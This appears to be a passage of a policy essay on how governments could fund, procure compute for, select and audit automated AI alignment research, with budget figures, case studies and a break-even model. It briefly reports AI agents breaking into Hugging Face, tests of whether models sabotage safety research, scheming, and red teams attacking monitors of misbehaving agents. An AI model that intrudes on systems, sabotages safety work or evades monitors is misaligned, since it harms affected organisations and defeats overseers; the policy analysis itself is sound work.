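The state could also raise the money by taxing the AI industry. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's compute spending would raise about $180 million a year if spending stayed at its early 2026 level.

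Smaller states have less room in their budgets. Anthropic was spending about £13 billion a year on compute (at $1.35 to the pound). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to spend £58.5 billion on all its research and development over four years, or £14.6 billion a year (DSIT, 2025). To match Anthropic's compute spending, Britain would have to give up nearly all of that budget or find new money. Matching only the lab's safety compute would cost about £530 million a year, based on the rough estimate of $360 million for six months.

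### What states spend on AI safety now

Britain spends much less than that. DSIT gave the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the next four years. It described the later funding, which is 0.4 percent of its research budget, as maintaining current operations. That £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise.

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main office for testing advanced AI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's figure is about $15 million because it includes part of a government loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more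 than three times as many staff.

The EU's AI Office mainly enforces the bloc's AI law. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help assessing risks from the most capable models.

Little of this money pays for automated alignment research. The institutes also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and CAISI works on technical standards. Most of the cost is people. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. In that budget, compute costs 8 percent as much as staff and overheads, or about $6 million, which three experts with a k of $2 million could use up.

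Premise 4 is therefore false for current spending. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution could reach $160 million, about two years of the British institute's planned budget.

The US could easily afford more. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the US gave it the same share of the government budget that Britain gives its counterpart. That figure depends on what counts as the government budget, and is closer to $350 million if the comparison uses all British public spending (about £1.3 trillion) and all US federal spending.

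Either figure is far above anything Congress has considered. A bill to establish CAISI permanently in law would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Even IFP's $84 million would be about a thousandth of the $81.1 billion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the draft bill that covers CAISI's parent department.

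However, political willingness to spend can change quickly. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the British government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this funding, but if the institute spent it evenly over the three years to 2029/30, its yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

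### Why a state that can pay may not

The US pledge of $5 billion for AI in science is weak evidence of willingness to spend. Kovac reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. So the pledge moved money towards AI within a shrinking total. An alignment programme funded in the same way would take money from other scientists, who would have good reason to object.

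Lawmakers at the same hearing also asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large gaps between the agency's planned 2026 spending and what it had allocated. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said he was not aware of the details.

The government's defence request for fiscal 2027 included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This is about 1,700 times what it requested for CAISI in the same year. Congress had not approved the $46 billion, and House appropriators called the proposed funding method "risky and uncoordinated". But the request shows that when a government wants the result badly enough, it can consider spending as much on compute as a frontier lab does.

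Politicians have less incentive to fund alignment research than a new military data centre. Some of the benefits of the research go to other countries, and if it works, voters see nothing happen. The data centre has a visible site, a contractor and local jobs.

A request can also be a poor guide to the final budget. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the NSF by 57 percent. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the bill lawmakers agreed on gave the agency $8.8 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before. Although Congress protected research in this case, a gap that large between request and budget is a problem for anyone planning a five-year alignment programme.

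### From a budget to a working machine

A government that wants to own alignment compute first needs its legislature to approve the money. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, but lawmakers released the fiscal 2026 science bill only in January. By the following 1 October, Congress had again passed none of its regular spending bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Agencies then usually run on a stopgap law, which keeps spending near the previous year's level and generally rules out new programmes. This could delay a compute programme by months even if both parties supported it.

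Britain sets most departmental budgets several years ahead, so the AI Security Institute already knows its basic funding to 2030. The government still has to buy the machine. In a tender, it publishes what it needs, invites bids and scores them against criteria announced in advance. This protects taxpayers from favouritism and inflated prices, but companies need time to prepare bids, and a losing bidder may challenge the decision. The government then negotiates a contract. Meanwhile, someone has to find or build a site with enough electricity and cooling. Once the supplier has delivered and tested the machine, the operator decides who may use it.

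The University of Edinburgh's supercomputer was delayed at the first step. A Conservative government announced it in October 2023. Labour took office the following July and shelved the project within weeks, saying its predecessor had never funded it. According to IT Pro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*, Labour reinstated the project about a year later. The project now has up to £750 million in funding.

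Construction began in 2026, and the building's frame was complete by September, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. That autumn, EPCC was still helping to procure the computer itself and expected the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* says the service will begin in the spring.

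That is about four and a half years from announcement to use. The cancellation accounts for less than a year of it, and even counting from the revival in June 2025, the project will take almost three years. Not all of that time is wasted, because the operators could not have used the computer without a building, and choosing the computer late will get them newer chips.

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, was built much faster. The government chose Bristol in September 2023 and committed £225 million that November. A first phase with 168 chips was running by mid-2024, and the full machine, with 5,448 chips, opened in July 2025. The project saved time by putting the computers in prefabricated units instead of waiting for a conventional building.

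In the EU, a single step can take almost that long. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, chose a site in Finland for the LUMI-AI machine in December 2024. It picked the French company Bull to lead the €387 million contract 21 months later (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The EU also has a February 2025 plan for much larger "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It hoped to raise €20 billion from public and private sources, mainly so that Europeans could train their own large models.

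| Machine | Public money | First announced | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | September 2023 | July 2025 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | October 2023 | Early 2028, if on schedule |
| New British AI supercomputer | £750 million | June 2026 | 2030, if on schedule |

The last machine in the table has the same budget as the one in Edinburgh but is a separate machine. *A decisive shift to power British AI* says the UK government wants British-designed chips to be a crucial part of it. That may be good industrial policy, but a buyer who only wanted alignment compute quickly would take whichever chips were available.

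If most alignment work had to happen within six to twelve months, none of these machines would be ready in time unless the government had started well before. Even Isambard-AI would miss the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's scenario by about four months. (Its small first phase would have been useful for much of it.)

Starting early has a drawback too. At the same scenario's growth rate, a lab's compute would increase about 45-fold over the 33 months from the revival of the Edinburgh machine to its expected opening. A public machine of fixed size that equalled a tenth of the lab's compute when ministers approved it would equal about 0.2 percent when it opened.

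### Who gets to use the machines

Most of these machines are not mainly for alignment research. The Edinburgh supercomputer will specialise in high-precision modelling and simulation, for work such as climate models and new materials. These calculations typically use numbers with about 16 significant digits, whereas much AI training needs only two or three, so the best machine for one is often poor value for the other. The £750 million is therefore not money for AI safety, or even mainly for AI.

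Isambard-AI is better suited to alignment experiments. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, Britain's pool of public AI computers for university researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The 2025 Spending Review included money to expand the pool twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A UK government policy paper promises the AI Security Institute guaranteed, dedicated access, so the institute would not have to compete for time whenever it wants to run an experiment.

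Other safety researchers will face heavy competition for government compute. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's fund for AI companies received requests for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year if every chip ran nonstop. The applicants' projects included frontier models and drug discovery platforms. They may have asked for more time than they needed because it was free, but a minister looking for economic growth could easily rank their projects above a test for scheming.

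Public supercomputers can train models and run open-weight ones, but they can't run closed models such as Claude. A state that wants its researchers to use the best closed models still has to buy tokens or negotiate for access.

### Renting instead of building

A government that needs compute quickly can rent GPUs from a cloud provider. It still needs a budget and a contract, but the building, chips and power already exist. A department may also have a framework contract, which fixes suppliers and terms in advance so that it can place orders without a new tender each time.

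At $2 per GPU-hour, £750 million would rent about 58,000 GPUs for a year, more than ten times as many as Isambard-AI has. The newest chips cost more, and an order of this size might push up the price, so the real number would be lower. Still, renting seems better if the need is urgent and may last only a year or two. Over five years of steady use, owning would probably be cheaper, because the state would not have to pay a provider's profit.

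The US has tried another way to avoid construction. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and students time on existing government machines, along with capacity and credits from companies. A year earlier, a federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The pilot could start without the full budget because it used existing machines, but researchers depended on what agencies and companies were willing to share.

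Governments can't always rent compute at short notice, because providers may have already promised their chips to labs. Some safety work is also too sensitive for a shared commercial data centre. An agency doing that work would need a secure facility, which brings back part of the delay.

### Promising to buy

A government can deal with a shortage by ordering capacity before it exists. Under an advance market commitment, it makes a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market if the product meets a specification agreed in advance. Britain's AI Hardware Plan sets aside £150 million to buy new inference chips on these terms. Start-ups can then develop a chip knowing they will have at least one customer if it performs well enough.

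The best-known precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine if regulators authorised it. Vaccinations began in December. For some other vaccines, the government paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished so that production could start without waiting for the results, and it accepted that some of this money would go to vaccines that failed.

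Operation Warp Speed shows that slow procurement is partly a choice. The government had emergency funds, used flexible contracts and treated a delay of several months as worse than wasting a few billion dollars. It could do the same for compute. But nearly everyone agreed that 2020 was an emergency, and many governments might not agree that alignment is urgent until it is almost too late to help.

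Vaccine makers faced the risk that nobody would need their product, and the government's promise to buy it removed that risk. GPU makers already have more customers than they can serve, so a similar promise would do less to speed up production.

A reservation would be more useful. As a hypothetical example, a government could pay a cloud provider $100 million now for the right to buy $500 million of computing capacity in 2028 at an agreed price. If alignment teams turned out not to need it, the government would lose the $100 million. A government could absorb that loss far more easily than a foundation could, which makes reservations one of the better uses of its larger budget. However, the provider would have to keep the capacity available, and the fee might be much higher if chips were scarce.

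### Compute as a gift

Governments can sometimes get compute without paying for it. Nvidia announced a five-year, $250 million pledge to British safety research on 14 October 2026. CNA notes that Britain has no major AI developer but wants a leading role in evaluating AI risks, partly through the AI Security Institute. Nvidia may have been drawn more by the country's expertise than by its budget.

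Nvidia's pledge comes to $50 million a year, about 60 percent of the budget the institute had planned before the October increase. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would keep about 2,850 GPUs running all year, roughly half as many as Isambard-AI has. It would also give 25 experts $2 million of compute each. However, Nvidia valued the pledge itself and has not yet said how many hours or which chips researchers will get.

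NVIDIA says most of the compute will go to the wider British safety and security research community. A share will go to three university partners, led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The compute has to support work on the safety and security of agents, including robots. Some of this work, such as making agents more secure, fits alignment research closely, while other projects explore new open-source designs for AI systems.

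Nvidia will pay for the compute through cloud companies with data centres in Britain. This avoids the wait for a new building, but researchers can't run anything until Nvidia has chosen the providers and agreed on the technical design and commercial terms. Nvidia's interest in the work is commercial as well as charitable, because some projects will use its security software. It also sells chips to the labs whose models the researchers may criticise. A government that relies on gifts is somewhat less independent than one that pays for compute with tax revenue.

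OpenAI and Anthropic have promised tokens on a similar scale. According to HM Treasury, the two companies are to provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. This is twice what the government is putting into the lab. The same arrangement could supply inference compute for alignment research. It might be fairly cheap for AI companies with spare capacity, since producing tokens costs them far less than they charge outsiders.

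### Requiring labs to reserve compute for safety

A state with power over the labs could make them set aside compute for safety research. The labs would pay for it, and the government would not have to buy any chips.

The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, combined with a monthly ceiling on risk and limits on the model that a lab may use for research. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

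By a rough calculation, such a rule could commit almost $4 billion a year of Anthropic's compute spending to safety research. That is a third of what the company was spending on compute for training, research and internal use, at the rate of early 2026, and about 50 times the budget that DSIT had planned for the British institute. Bengio and colleagues count whole research budgets, including salaries, so this covers only part of their proposal. The safety researchers would also have access to the newest models and would not have to wait for a tender.

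A regulator could check some of this from outside. Gan points to research suggesting that large quantities of compute are detectable, that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell training from inference. None of these methods shows whether a training run is for safety. Because safety and product work overlap, a lab could probably meet a high quota just by relabelling its runs.

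The transparency that the AI Futures Project proposes may help, because outside researchers could dispute the labels if labs had to describe the work in public. But publication could also give rivals useful methods, and a regulator would need technical staff to settle the disputes.

The right minimum is also hard to determine before anyone knows how well automated safety research works. Gan finds that, in the model, committing early to a constant share does only slightly worse than waiting for that information, unless safety work also advances capabilities. In that case, the rule also affects how fast the lab progresses and how much service customers lose. Regulators would also find this kind of safety work the hardest to label, so a quota is least reliable where labs have the most to gain from safety research.

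In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the conditional approach that IFP favours. The incentives would apply only once automated research passes a risk threshold, whereas a fixed quota would apply whether or not a lab's research had become dangerous. A lab could then move resources from its riskiest research into making further automation safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing frontier AI development would outweigh the harm from bad regulation. They also warn that their approach will be impossible without preparation now. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination.

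Such a requirement works best for the country where the lab operates. The US has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic that Britain lacks, whatever either country spends. Britain could make safety commitments a condition of selling AI services in Britain, but a lab might decide that the British market is worth less than the compute those commitments would require.

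## Whether governments can choose and judge safety research

A government has to decide which research to give money or compute, and later judge whether the results are sound. Premise 5 depends as much on doing both well as on fast procurement. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a large competition for alignment grants and then lost several members of the team that organised it.

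### Choosing, hiring and checking

A government that funds safety research has to predict from proposals which projects will be useful, then check finished results, such as a proof, a set of test scores or a claim that a training method removes deception. Ministers can't do either themselves, so they need some way of recognising good judgment in the people they hire to do it.

Resolution's founders call the skill of choosing and judging research "meta-research taste". They compare it to the way some sciences give larger labs to professors who do well early on. A ministry can copy this by hiring people with strong publication records. But automated alignment research is so new that hardly anyone has a long record in it, and a good experimenter may be a poor judge of theory.

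A government may be good at choosing safety research but bad at judging the results, or the reverse. For example, it might pick 60 excellent projects and then have nobody free to read what they produce.

### Sixty projects from 800 applications

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private investment for commercial alignment work. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research.

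The institute wanted ideas from many fields and welcomed people who had never worked on alignment. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, set a tight timetable. Expressions of interest were due by 10 September, and the institute planned to choose a shortlist by 17 September. Each shortlisted team would spend four weeks improving its full proposal with the help of a research sponsor. The institute would make final decisions by 19 November.

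UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If ten people had split them over the planned five working days, each person would have read 16 a day, at about half an hour per application. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals.

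UK AISI announced the 60 winners on 19 February 2026, three months after the last planned date for decisions. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the government timed the announcement for an AI summit in India, so some winners may have heard earlier. By then the fund had grown by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI had provided £5.6 million of the increase, and the other new backers included Microsoft and the Australian government. Awards averaged about £450,000, and roughly one in 13 applicants received one.

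The process took 29 weeks from launch to announcement. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution took six, but Coefficient Giving had only one team to assess. The slower process also reached people a donor might never have met. One grant went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour. Their plans include studying how developers could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

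It is too early to know whether these were good choices. A fair test would also include what became of the 41 shortlisted proposals the institute turned down, since a fund can look successful simply because its applicants were good.

### Evidence that others trust the institute

Companies and foundations paid into a fund, and a government team selected the projects. OpenAI said its grant would not influence the selection and would only pay for more of the proposals that had already passed review. OpenAI thought the institute was well placed to direct the money because it had experience with research funding, a working application process and a large pool of reviewed proposals.

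Support from companies and foundations is some evidence that a government team can choose safety research well, but OpenAI's £5.6 million is a small sum for the company. The institute also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which gives both companies a reason to stay on good terms with it. Foundations such as Schmidt Sciences have less to gain from good relations with the institute, so their support is better evidence.

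The institute has a stronger record in testing models. *Director AISI*, a UK AISI job advert, says that researchers worldwide use Inspect, the institute's free software for evaluating AI models. In spring 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that several governments had taken up its results on Anthropic's model Mythos.

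Labs also let the institute test their safety measures. According to UK AISI's *Control Red Team*, about a dozen people have spent two years breaking developers' safeguards. A newer group attacks the monitors that companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to catch misbehaving agents.

These skills are useful for checking research. But testers soon learn whether an attack on a monitor works, while someone choosing between two theories of how models learn may wait years to find out whether they chose correctly.

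### The second round and the departures

In February 2026 UK AISI said that applications for the fund's next round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated this. The institute later wrote on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

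The loss of staff is a more plausible explanation than a budget cut, though this is a guess. The government had already set the institute's basic funding until 2030, and in June, Irving and several members of the alignment team, which had run the fund, left to found Resolution.

Irving said he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called the institute his favourite job so far, urged experienced researchers to apply for his post, and agreed to stay on as an adviser. He also thought government friction had decreased in many ways, because officials give more freedom to teams that get results.

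People tend to be polite when they leave a job, so this is only weak evidence that Irving had no frustrations. But it doesn't support the idea that low pay or bureaucracy made him leave. Irving had left Google DeepMind to join the institute, though he believed at the time that most of the safety research he wanted to do was better suited to a lab. He later called this "a bad take", after finding much more scope for independent research than he expected.

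Irving was speaking only for himself, and his colleagues may have had other reasons. Resolution's founders explain at length why they did not join a lab, but not why they couldn't do the same work in government. One possible reason is money, because their plans for hiring and tokens were expensive and the institute's budget also had to cover its other work.

The departures show that a government's technical judgment may depend on very few people, though they don't show that public employment repels good researchers. Irving worked at the institute for a little over two years, so a five-year programme would need to replace someone like him at least twice.

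Other senior staff changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had earlier become interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said his appointment appeared to confirm the institute's focus on national security. By August 2026 he was returning to GCHQ, and the government had scrapped DSIT, the department that founded the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The following month, the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back as chief technology officer because of personal circumstances (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

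The new director, Henry de Zoete, had helped set up the institute, and Leung stayed as vice-chair, so there was some continuity. But an applicant who had relied on the promised summer round would have found different leadership, a different department and no open competition.

### What public employers pay

The institute's adverts for research scientists and engineers offer much less than a lab does.

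| Job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| UK AISI researcher or engineer, London, September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| UK AISI director, 2026 | £100,000–£162,500 |
| Anthropic alignment researcher, London, undated | £250,000–£270,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic alignment researcher, San Francisco, March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |

The institute needs an exception to normal civil service pay even to offer its current salaries. The base salary in its highest research grade is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 almost doubles it. The government also contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary (about £21,600) to a pension, which brings the total to roughly £167,000. Anthropic's London offer is at least 50 percent higher, excluding equity.

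The pay gap has probably grown. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 in an earlier listing for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* in San Francisco, and up to $500,000 in a 2026 listing with the same title. UK AISI has said it would consider paying a research director more than its usual maximum of £145,000, but it would have to pay far more than that to compete.

The institute has about 100 technical staff. If their average pay were £105,000, raising it to £260,000 would cost £15.5 million a year, a quarter of the institute's planned budget. Ministers would find it awkward to defend paying them all more than the prime minister.

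High pay is easier to justify for someone who decides how to spend a lot of compute, because a government that saved on salaries could waste far more on tokens. An expert with a k of $2 million directs about £1.5 million of compute a year. An extra £155,000 in salary is about a tenth of that, so it is worth paying if the better candidate raises the usefulness of that compute by more than about a tenth.

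Researchers care about more than money. The institute offers them direct influence on government policy, early access to several companies' models and an inside view of those companies' control measures, whereas a lab employee mostly sees one company's. It has already hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and researchers of any nationality may be able to join its red team. But applicants must pass security checks and up to six stages of selection, so a lab could easily make an offer first.

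### More results than reviewers can read

Public funders often control spending by asking for regular reports. The Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, offers up to £200,000 per project. It normally pays a month in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones.

Judging research by milestones and reports works reasonably well when a few people spend a year on a project and an official can read what they write. A team with AI agents might meet a year's milestones in a week, and the agents could write the reports too. If a milestone is to test five methods on three models, meeting it is little evidence that the tests were any good.

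Paying grants in arrears also works better for salaries than for compute. A group that spent $135,000 on tokens in a week, as Resolution did, would have to cover the bill itself until the government repaid it, unless the fund made an exceptional advance payment. A full Challenge Fund grant would pay for two such weeks, and the largest standard Alignment Project grant would pay for ten.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 projects each produce two results a year and that a reviewer needs a day to check each result. Checking them all takes 120 days, or about half of one person's working year. If agents raise output to 100 results per project a year, checking takes 6,000 days and needs about 27 reviewers. The government would have to recruit those reviewers from the same small group of experts who could otherwise be directing research.

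Choosing projects may also get harder. Agents make it easy to write a convincing proposal, so the next competition could attract several thousand applications, and reviewers would learn less about the applicants from the quality of the writing.

Governments can use agents for some of the reviewing. The institute's red team already expects its staff to rely heavily on language models to automate attacks and analysis. In April 2026 the institute published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage safety research. It would need to know whether agents would do this before trusting them with the research or the review. But the reviewing agents would make mistakes too, some of them hard to catch.

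A funder with few reviewers could concentrate on results that are easy to check, such as machine-checked proofs, but it would then neglect many questions whose answers are harder to judge.

### Whether public money rewards the wrong research

Some critics think that a very large public budget would push the field towards the wrong questions. In their view, politicians who can't judge the proposals would either spread the money for political reasons or defer to the field's recognised experts. The money would also attract many researchers who relabel their existing work as alignment. Once these newcomers were the majority, they would review most of the papers and grants, and their idea of good research would become the standard. People who work on the hardest problems might then have to disguise their projects to win funding.

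Critics compare government funding of safety research to cancer research, which received large sums after politicians declared war on the disease. Much of the work may have been useless, but clinical trials eventually showed which treatments helped patients. Alignment has no such test for its most serious dangers, because nobody can safely release a superhuman system to see whether it deceives people. Reviewers may therefore favour problems with clear feedback and neglect the more dangerous ones.

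A large, inefficient system can still achieve more than a tiny efficient one. Three hundred perfectly coordinated cancer researchers would probably have discovered much less than the large, wasteful field that exists. Machine learning has received plenty of public money and made rapid progress, perhaps because its experiments give clear results and its leading conferences reject about three quarters of submissions. Universities support a lot of specialised research that ministers don't understand. Private funders, like governments, often rely on reputation.

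Much depends on whether bad research only wastes money or also gets in the way of good research. Suppose a field produces 2,000 results a year, of which 60 percent are useful, and its reviewers have just enough time to check them all, so they find all 1,200 useful results. A public programme then pays for agents that raise output to 20,000 results, of which 10 percent are useful. The field now has 2,000 useful results, but its reviewers can still check only 2,000 results in total. If they choose these at random, they find only about 200 useful ones.

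In this invented case, the extra money makes things worse even though it produces more useful research. A filter that removed 95 percent of the useless results and kept all the useful ones would raise the number of useful results found to about 1,380, slightly more than before the extra money. So inefficient public funding is much less harmful where good automatic checks exist.

Public money could also advance capabilities by accident. The Alignment Project is supporting Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who study a training method that follows a known probability distribution. The method might make it easier to predict what a model will learn. But they will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which any developer would want. Philanthropies fund work with the same drawback, but a larger budget would fund more of it.

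Specialists ran the Alignment Project and rejected most applicants, so it does not look like the critics' scenario so far. But its budget was far smaller than the sums that worry the critics. To spend £2.7 billion at the same average grant, the institute would have to fund 6,000 projects, more than seven times the number that applied in the first round. It would have to lower its standards, attract many more good applicants or make much larger grants.

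### Paying others to choose

A government that has too few experts can delegate some decisions, most simply by appointing a board of outside scientists. UK AISI asked expert advisers to guide the direction and research focus of the Alignment Project. The advisers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, a researcher from Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

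In a small field, the best advisers often have an interest in which projects get funded. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for an AI system designed to be easier to inspect. The advisers guided the fund's overall direction, while reviewers and a moderation board assessed proposals, so the grant is not evidence of favouritism. A government that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant might have few qualified people left.

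A government can also give a lump sum to an expert organisation that then makes smaller grants, which is called regranting. Resolution's founders say they may try it, partly to help smaller groups that struggle to attract large donors. The British government could then pay people it used to employ to choose which groups to fund. However, Resolution might favour approaches close to its own, and groups hoping for its money might hesitate to criticise it.

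Governments can also rely on each other's judgment of research. Canada's AI safety institute funded four projects as part of the British-led programme, at $165,000 each for the first year, according to CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project*. A smaller country that joins an existing competition doesn't have to build its own, but it has less control over the research questions.

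Under a matching scheme, the government adds a pound to every pound that an approved donor gives. If it sets aside £50 million and donors give enough to use all of it, researchers get £100 million. Donors are spending their own money, so they have a reason to choose carefully, and the government only has to decide which donors to approve.

But the public money then follows the donors' preferences, including their blind spots. Research that no donor likes gets nothing from either side. A lab could also use the scheme to make taxpayers cover half the cost of research that mainly benefits its products. The government could exclude labs or match neglected topics at a higher rate, but it would need some technical judgment to decide which topics are neglected. (In the Alignment Project private money followed a public selection, so the private funders were the ones borrowing judgment.)

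### Agencies with freer rules

Some governments have set up research agencies that rely on individuals instead of committees to choose projects. At DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, programme managers usually come from universities or industry for three to five years. Each proposes a goal, chooses teams to pursue it and can stop funding those that make poor progress. DARPA can also use flexible contracts that avoid many federal procurement rules. The UK Parliament gave its research agency ARIA similar freedom and exempted it from freedom of information law.

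This arrangement could address several of the problems above. A programme manager can support an unpopular idea without persuading a panel whose members share the field's usual opinions. Short terms also suit experts who want to return to research, and an agency that expects people to leave can plan for it.

But giving one person so much power makes hiring even more important, and secrecy makes that person's mistakes harder to spot. Conflicts of interest are also a problem. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned over his job at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody accused him of acting improperly, and both organisations said they had kept his two roles separate. Still, an agency that funds research on AI risks has to consider how its decisions look when its chair works for an AI company.

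DARPA's best-known successes also had results that were easy to check. No vehicle finished its 2004 race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, but five finished the 2005 race. Anyone could see the improvement, including the generals who might buy the technology. A programme manager who claims to have reduced scheming in AI models can't demonstrate it so simply.

### What a state has to know for itself

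Even a government that delegates most decisions needs some experts of its own to choose the delegates, notice conflicts of interest and decide what counts as success. Defining success matters because a delegate could raise test scores without making models safer.

Governments also have to audit the results, though they don't need to read them all. Suppose a delegate reports 1,000 results, of which 100 are unsound, and the government re-examines 50 chosen at random. If its reviewers recognise every unsound result they see, the chance of finding at least one is better than 99 percent. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance falls to about 40 percent, and they will greatly underestimate how many results are unsound.

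Sampling saves a lot of reading, but the reviewers still need to be good. A government could test them by adding a few results with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. The institute's red team similarly attacks a lab's monitors to find out what they miss.

Ten experts might be enough to run such an audit. At £260,000 each, they would cost £2.6 million a year, less than 3 percent of a £100 million programme. If they stayed for about two years on average, as Irving did, the government would have to replace five of them every year, at a salary that ministers were willing to defend.

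## When a larger budget makes up for delay and poor choices

A government that buys slowly and chooses badly could still pay for more useful research than a quick, well-informed philanthropy if it spends enough and has enough time. A simple model illustrates roughly how much is enough, but it does not come from the economic literature, and several of its inputs are guesses.

V = e × min(B, k × N) × (T − d)

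- V is the useful spending that a funder manages by a deadline T, counted in years from now. If T is earlier than d, V is zero.
- B is the funder's yearly budget.
- N is the number of experts available to direct the work.
- k is the compute that each expert can usefully direct and check in a year.
- d is the delay, in years, before spending starts.
- e is the share of the money that goes to worthwhile research.

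The term min(B, k × N) is the smaller of the budget and the amount that the experts can use.

In a hypothetical example, a philanthropy has $100 million a year, starts after six weeks (0.12 years) and spends 80 percent of its money well. A state has $2 billion a year, starts after two years and spends 40 percent well. The philanthropy's budget is close to the base of Resolution's grant, if Resolution spent it all in one year, and the state's delay is roughly how long Isambard-AI took. No government spends close to $2 billion a year on alignment research today. The shares spent well (e) are guesses, because nobody has measured them.

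### With plenty of experts, delay matters most

If the supply of experts does not limit spending, the philanthropy adds $80 million of useful spending a year, and the state adds $800 million a year once it starts. The state overtakes the philanthropy after about 2.2 years, when each has usefully spent about $167 million.

If R is the state's useful spending per year divided by the philanthropy's, the break-even time is

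T* = d(state) + [d(state) − d(philanthropy)] / (R − 1)

Here R is 10, so the state needs about eleven weeks of spending to make up for two years of waiting. The table changes one assumption about the state at a time.

| Change to the state | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years |
| Budget of $20 billion | 2.0 years |
| Budget of $1 billion | 2.5 years |
| Budget of $200 million | Never |
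| Only 20 percent of the money well spent | 2.5 years |
| 80 percent well spent | 2.1 years |
| Delay of one year | 1.1 years |
| Delay of six months | 0.5 years |

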